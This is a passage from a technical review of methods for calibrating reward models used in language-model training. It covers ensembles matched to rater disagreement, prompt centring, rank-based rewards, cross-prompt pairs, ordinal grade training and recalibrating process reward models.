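and the loss is 0.87. If the margins are the other way round, the loss is 1.76. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.64 in both cases, because it only checks that each preferred response scores higher. With one comparison per group, the two losses are identical, so a developer can mix pairs with and without a strength signal.

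In simulations with known utilities and artificial response times, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. A control version trained on shuffled response times did not show this gain, so the gain depended on information in the response times. Kaufmann and colleagues also report better sample efficiency for language tasks, using agreement between annotators as the signal.

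The paper tests whether a model has learned preference strength by correlating the true and predicted sizes of utility differences. Multiplying all scores by 5 doesn't change this correlation, so a high value is no evidence that a margin of 2 means an 88% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred. The ranking loss doesn't keep margins on that scale either, because it also trains the difference between two margins to predict which preference is stronger. The probability that one preference is stronger than another is different from the probability that one response is preferred, which is what a margin is supposed to imply.

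### Matching an ensemble to disagreement

A margin near zero can mean that two responses are equally good or that raters are sharply divided. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent the division directly by training several reward functions and giving each a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of functions that score a response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer the first response, reward functions with 70% of the weight should score it higher.

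In theory, an ensemble needs only a modest number of reward functions. Suppose it has k of them, each matching the preferences of one annotator drawn at random. If a share p of all annotators prefers the first response, the squared gap between p and the share of reward functions that score that response higher averages p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The typical gap is therefore at most 10 percentage points with 25 reward functions and at most 5 with 100.

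Nobody observes annotators' complete preferences, so this construction can't be used in practice. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even with one prompt and exact vote shares. Their practical method adds reward models one at a time, training each on the calibration error the others leave.

They report a lower squared error than the best possible single deterministic reward function. That standard is easy to beat because, under their definition, a single function puts all its weight on one response. On a pair with a 70–30 split, its squared error is at least 0.3² = 0.09. A conventional model that converts its margin into a probability could output 70% and have no error. The ensemble's advantage over a well-fitted margin is that each of its reward functions ranks responses consistently, so a developer can train a separate policy on each.

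The ensemble needs several votes per pair for a reliable target, and every member has to score every response. Halpern and colleagues caution that many different mixtures of preferences produce the same vote shares, so a member of the ensemble doesn't necessarily correspond to any real group of people. Because the definition uses only the order of scores within a prompt, each member can have its own arbitrary prompt offsets.

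### Subtracting a prompt's level

For levels, the most common correction is centring. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection tests suggest, subtracting a prompt's average score removes real differences in quality along with the offset. More sampling can't prevent this. To see why, write a response's score as

r(x, y) = q(x) + d(x, y) + c(x),

where q(x) is the true average quality of the sampled responses, d(x, y) is how much better this response is than that average, and c(x) is the prompt offset. Sampling more responses gives a more precise estimate of the average score, q(x) + c(x), but the scores alone contain no information that separates q(x) from c(x).

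Suppose the responses to an easy prompt have true qualities of 8 and 6, and those to a hard prompt have 4 and 2. After centring, the two responses to each prompt score +1 and −1. A filter that keeps the top half of all four responses would keep the one of quality 4 and discard the one of quality 6.

Another option is to subtract the score of one reference response from every score on the same prompt. This would remove only the offset if the reference were equally good on every prompt. A response from the starting language model doesn't meet that condition, because the model does worse on hard prompts. A fixed, useless reply comes closer, but its score explains only a minority of the variation in a pairwise model's levels, so most of the variation would remain. Subtracting also turns the reward model's error on the reference response into a new offset of the same size in every score on the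 prompt.

Centring is appropriate when differences between prompts don't matter, as in group-relative training. It also suits a developer who wants the responses that are best for their prompt, however hard the prompt is.

Removing an offset while keeping real differences takes labels. If the main problem is that whole kinds of prompt score too high or too low, a developer can fit

P(acceptable) = σ(a · r + b_k),

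with one slope a for all prompts and a separate constant b_k for each kind k, such as coding or poetry. In the earlier example, 90% of coding responses with scores near 3 were acceptable, but only 60% of poems. The log-odds are 2.2 and 0.4, so with a slope of 1 the developer should lower the poems' scores by 1.8 points relative to code. About 200 labelled responses of each kind would fix each constant to within about 0.3.

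A developer who wants equal error rates instead of equal probabilities should choose a threshold for each kind of prompt directly. Neither approach corrects offsets that vary from one coding prompt to another.

### Replacing scores with ranks

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) goes further than centring. It replaces a response's score with a "calibrated reward", the share of a reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting a tie as half. A response that outscores 83 of 100 sampled responses gets 0.83.

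Any change to a prompt's scores that preserves their order leaves the ranks unchanged, so this correction removes offsets, stretching and curved distortions. It also removes every real difference between prompts, because responses sampled from the reference model are, apart from ties, spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, with an average of 0.5. For example, if the reference model always gets one maths problem wrong and another right, its highest-scoring wrong answer to the first gets nearly 1, while its lowest-scoring right answer to the second gets nearly 0.

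The method also discards margins. One hundred almost identical responses still receive ranks from 0 to 1, so small errors in the scores become large differences in reward. Conversely, once a trained policy produces responses that score higher than all 100 samples, those responses all get a reward of 1, however much they differ.

Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and plotted score against rank to show that reward models are "typically miscalibrated". On most prompts the points lay well away from the diagonal, and the distance varied from prompt to prompt. This test doesn't measure margin calibration. A model whose margins are exact log-odds would fail it if its scores on a prompt were normally distributed, because the scores would crowd together in the middle and spread out at the ends, making the plot S-shaped. The variation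 between prompts does show that one formula can't convert scores into ranks for every prompt, but it could reflect real differences in how much the responses vary.

Ranks worked well as a training reward. Balashankar and colleagues trained policies with PPO and compared their win rates against the starting model at similar distances from it. Ranks outperformed raw scores and three other published methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, and did about as well as the best of these on summarisation. They also roughly matched GRPO. A larger reward model judged the wins, and it agreed with human labels only about 77% of the time.

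The extra compute goes into sampling, since 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts is a million responses to generate and score before training starts. Using fewer samples makes the estimated ranks less accurate. With 100 samples per prompt, the estimate for a response whose true rank is 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05. Balashankar and colleagues prove a bound that, at this sample size, puts every estimate for a prompt within 0.14 of the true rank with 95% probability. Tightening that bound to 0.05 at the same probability would take about 740 samples per prompt.

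### Training on pairs from different prompts

Centring and ranks discard the differences between prompts. A reward model can learn those differences from pairs in which each response answers a different prompt. If the model had a separate offset for each of 50,000 prompts, linking them all would require at least 49,999 such pairs. A network that computes offsets from shared features should need fewer.

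Sun and colleagues also recommend these pairs because their labels should contain fewer mistakes. They assume that a rater picks the better response more reliably when the gap in quality is larger. Two responses from one language model to the same prompt are often similar, while responses to different prompts also vary because the prompts differ. In one of their examples, raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varied as much between prompts as quality varies within a prompt, the same raters would label 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

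Experiments by Sun and colleagues supported the prediction. They trained reward models on 40,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness or harmlessness data, with responses from six language models, and used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses. Training on cross-prompt pairs led to better selections than training on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the same-prompt pairs were the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. When they were the best and worst of ten, cross-prompt pairs brought little benefit but did no clear harm.

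Best-of-n selection doesn't depend on prompt offsets, so these results show better ranking within prompts but don't test whether scores are comparable across prompts. The labels also came from an existing reward model with simulated errors, not from people. That model can compare any two scores, even from different prompts, but if its prompt offsets are arbitrary, the new model learns them as differences in quality.

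Human raters may find it difficult to compare a poem with a tax answer even when one is much better, whereas the theory assumes that only the gap in quality affects the error rate. Raters would need a common standard, such as which response served its user better. A language model can apply such a standard cheaply, though its ratings may vary more between prompts than human ratings do, as Claude Sonnet 5.5's did on HelpSteer. Where software can check answers, pairs can be labeled without raters, because any correct answer counts as better than any incorrect one. Existing ratings also supply pairs, such as a response rated 4 on one prompt and a response rated 1 on another.

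Wherever the labels come from, a model can predict many of them from the prompts alone if the winning responses in cross-prompt pairs come mostly from easy prompts. A developer can prevent this by taking one good and one bad response from each of two prompts and comparing each good response with the other prompt's bad one. The training data should still include same-prompt pairs, since they directly train the ranking within a prompt.

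### Training on absolute grades

If a dataset has a grade for each response, a reward model can learn to predict those grades without any comparisons. This can improve both score margins and score levels, though the margins will need to be converted to probabilities.

Peng and colleagues train their ordinal model, WildReward, on four grades inferred from users' reactions: 1 for rejecting the response, 2 for correcting an error, 3 for engaging with it positively, and 4 for explicit satisfaction. The model answers three yes-or-no questions about each response: is its grade above 1, above 2, and above 3? If pₖ is the predicted probability that the grade y is above k, the loss is the sum of three ordinary log losses:

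L = −Σ [ 1(y > k) · log pₖ + 1(y ≤ k) · log(1 − pₖ) ], for k = 1, 2, 3.

Here 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. To turn the three probabilities into one score, note that a grade equals 1 plus the number of thresholds it exceeds. A grade of 3, for example, exceeds 1 and 2, and 1 + 2 = 3. The expected grade is therefore

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

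Suppose the model predicts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.8. The same predictions imply probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 for grades 1 to 4, which also average to a grade of 2.8. If the user's reaction is graded 3, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.7 − log 0.8 = 0.69. It would be 1.53 for a 2 and 3.73 for a 1, so the loss increases with the size of the mistake.

An offset added to every score on a prompt does not cancel in this loss. Each term is lowest when pₖ equals the share of similar responses with a grade above k, so raising every score on a prompt increases the loss unless the grades are also higher. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski held the data and base model fixed, training on full ratings improved selection across prompts.

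The score still depends on a choice of scale. Peng and colleagues point out that the formula for R assumes equal steps between grades because it counts each threshold once, although the loss makes no such assumption. A response that users either love or reject, with an even chance of a 4 or a 1, scores 2.5, the same as one equally likely to earn a 2 or a 3. Margins also aren't log-odds. They can't exceed 3, so the Bradley-Terry formula would never give more than 95% confidence.

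Training on ratings needn't reduce pairwise accuracy. Wang and colleagues had both ratings and preferences for the same responses. A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings reached 93.0% on RewardBench, against 91.5% with regular Bradley-Terry training and 92.7% with the scaled loss, starting from the same model. Training on ratings first and then with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss gave the best accuracy but lost the 0-to-4 rating scale, and the final model's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues recommend rating-trained models for filtering by an absolute threshold. A developer who wants to add preference pairs and keep the scale should keep the rating loss throughout training.

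Errors in the grades become errors in the scores. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 of 186,000 labels, which came from users complaining about a justified refusal. When they trained the smaller model without this correction, its accuracy on RM-Bench pairs where refusal is the better response fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy on harmless requests, where answering is better, rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. Mislabelling 0.3% of the data had taught the model to penalise refusals in general. Training on grades can also produce a model that scores only the prompt, so a developer should check the trained model on a balanced pool.

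*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* obtains grades without requiring a grade for every response. Its model also predicts a probability for each rating but learns from preference pairs. The probability that the chosen response is better is the probability that its rating is higher, if one draws a rating for each response independently. Suppose the chosen response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 for ratings 1 to 4, and the rejected one has 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Then

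P(chosen rated higher) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.61.

The reverse preference has a probability of 0.17, and the remaining 0.22 is the probability of a tie. Anyone reading these as preference probabilities has to split the 0.22 between the two preferences so that they add up to 1.

Preference pairs alone still don't give the ratings an absolute meaning. When the model is certain of its ratings, a pair rated 2 and 1 has the same loss as a pair rated 4 and 3. When it is uncertain, the loss pushes the chosen response towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom, even if both are poor. The paper therefore labels some responses as good, normal or bad, so that the model learns which part of the scale to use. With these labels, average ranking accuracy on three benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points across four model sizes.

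### Recalibrating absolute scores for each policy

Process reward models show why an absolute scale isn't a permanent fix. They score a partial solution, often to a maths problem, and developers often read the score as the probability that continuing from there will lead to a correct answer. That probability depends on which language model continues. A strong model may correctly finish a half-written proof that a weak one would get wrong, but the process reward model gives the proof the same score in either case, because its input doesn't identify the language model.

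In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured the error by having six language models continue the same partial solution many times and counting correct answers. They used MATH500, a set of competition problems, and harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American AIME contests. The table shows the ECE of a leading process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, before and after their correction.

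| Language model | MATH500 solved in one attempt | ECE on MATH500 | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.24 → 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.28 → 0.08 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.09 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.35 → 0.10 |

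The scores mostly overestimated success. On MATH500, the error was nearly three times as large for the weakest language model as for the strongest. The ECE doesn't follow this pattern on AIME, but when every bin gets equal weight, the error is again highest for the weakest model (0.49, against 0.37 for R1-Qwen-7B). The error also depends on the problems, since every language model except the weakest had a larger ECE on AIME than on MATH500.

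If scores overestimate the chance of success, a system that uses them to decide how many attempts to make will make too few. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the system needs about log(0.01) / log(1 − p) attempts for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. That is 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 90 if p is 0.05. When Park and colleagues used the raw scores to set the number of attempts on MATH500, the system made barely more than one attempt per problem. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 23% of the problems, compared with 48% when it always made 64 attempts. With corrected scores, it solved 46% using about two thirds as many attempts.

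The correction retrains the final layer of the process reward model on 500 training problems to predict success rates measured for a given language model. The retrained layer predicts a low, middle and high estimate, and the system uses the low one to avoid stopping too early. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression helped when the scores were uniformly too high, as for the weakest models, but typically failed on AIME. They change every score by the same rule, whereas the retrained layer can treat different problems and stages of a solution differently. The correction requires a large number of extra continuations. A constant prediction of zero would do as well as the near-zero ECE reported for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, because that model solves only 0.4% of the problems.

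Scores can need recalibration when the policy changes, even for finished responses, whose quality doesn't depend on what a policy writes next. Suppose half the responses a reward model was trained on were good, as were 70% of those it scored at 0.7. A new policy produces good responses only 20% of the time. If its good responses resemble the old good ones and its bad responses resemble the old bad ones, the odds that a response scored at 0.7 is good fall by a factor of four, from 7:3 to 7:12, or a 37% chance. A few hundred labelled responses from the new policy are enough to estimate such a shift. If the new responses contain mistakes that the reward model doesn't detect, shifting the scores won't help and the reward model needs new training data.

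### Choosing a correction

Converting scores to ranks, or training further on same-prompt pairs, can undo an earlier correction. Fitting a temperature last is safe because it preserves every ranking.

| Fault | Correction | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Margins too large or small by one factor | Divide by a temperature fitted on held-out pairs | Goes out of date when the policy or the prompts change |
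| Margins wrong by a factor that varies with their size | Fit a monotone curve | Needs more labels, and gives some pairs identical confidence |
| Margins don't reflect strength of preference | Use the scaled loss, or rank comparisons by strength | Margins may no longer be log-odds, so fit a temperature afterwards |
| Margins hide disagreement between raters | Match an ensemble to vote shares | Needs several votes per pair and several models |
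| One kind of prompt scores too high or too low | Fit a constant for each kind, using labels | Offsets within each kind remain |
| Offsets disturb a use that needs only same-prompt comparisons | Subtract the prompt's mean score | Erases real differences between prompts |
| Offsets and stretching disturb policy training | Replace scores with ranks among sampled responses | Magnifies trivial differences, and erases real ones between prompts |
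| Training leaves offsets undetermined | Add pairs from different prompts | The model copies the labeller's errors about prompts |
| Scores have no absolute meaning | Train on grades | The model copies errors in the grades, or scores the prompt instead of the response |
| Absolute scores overstate a new policy's success | Refit on that policy's own responses | New kinds of mistake need new training data |
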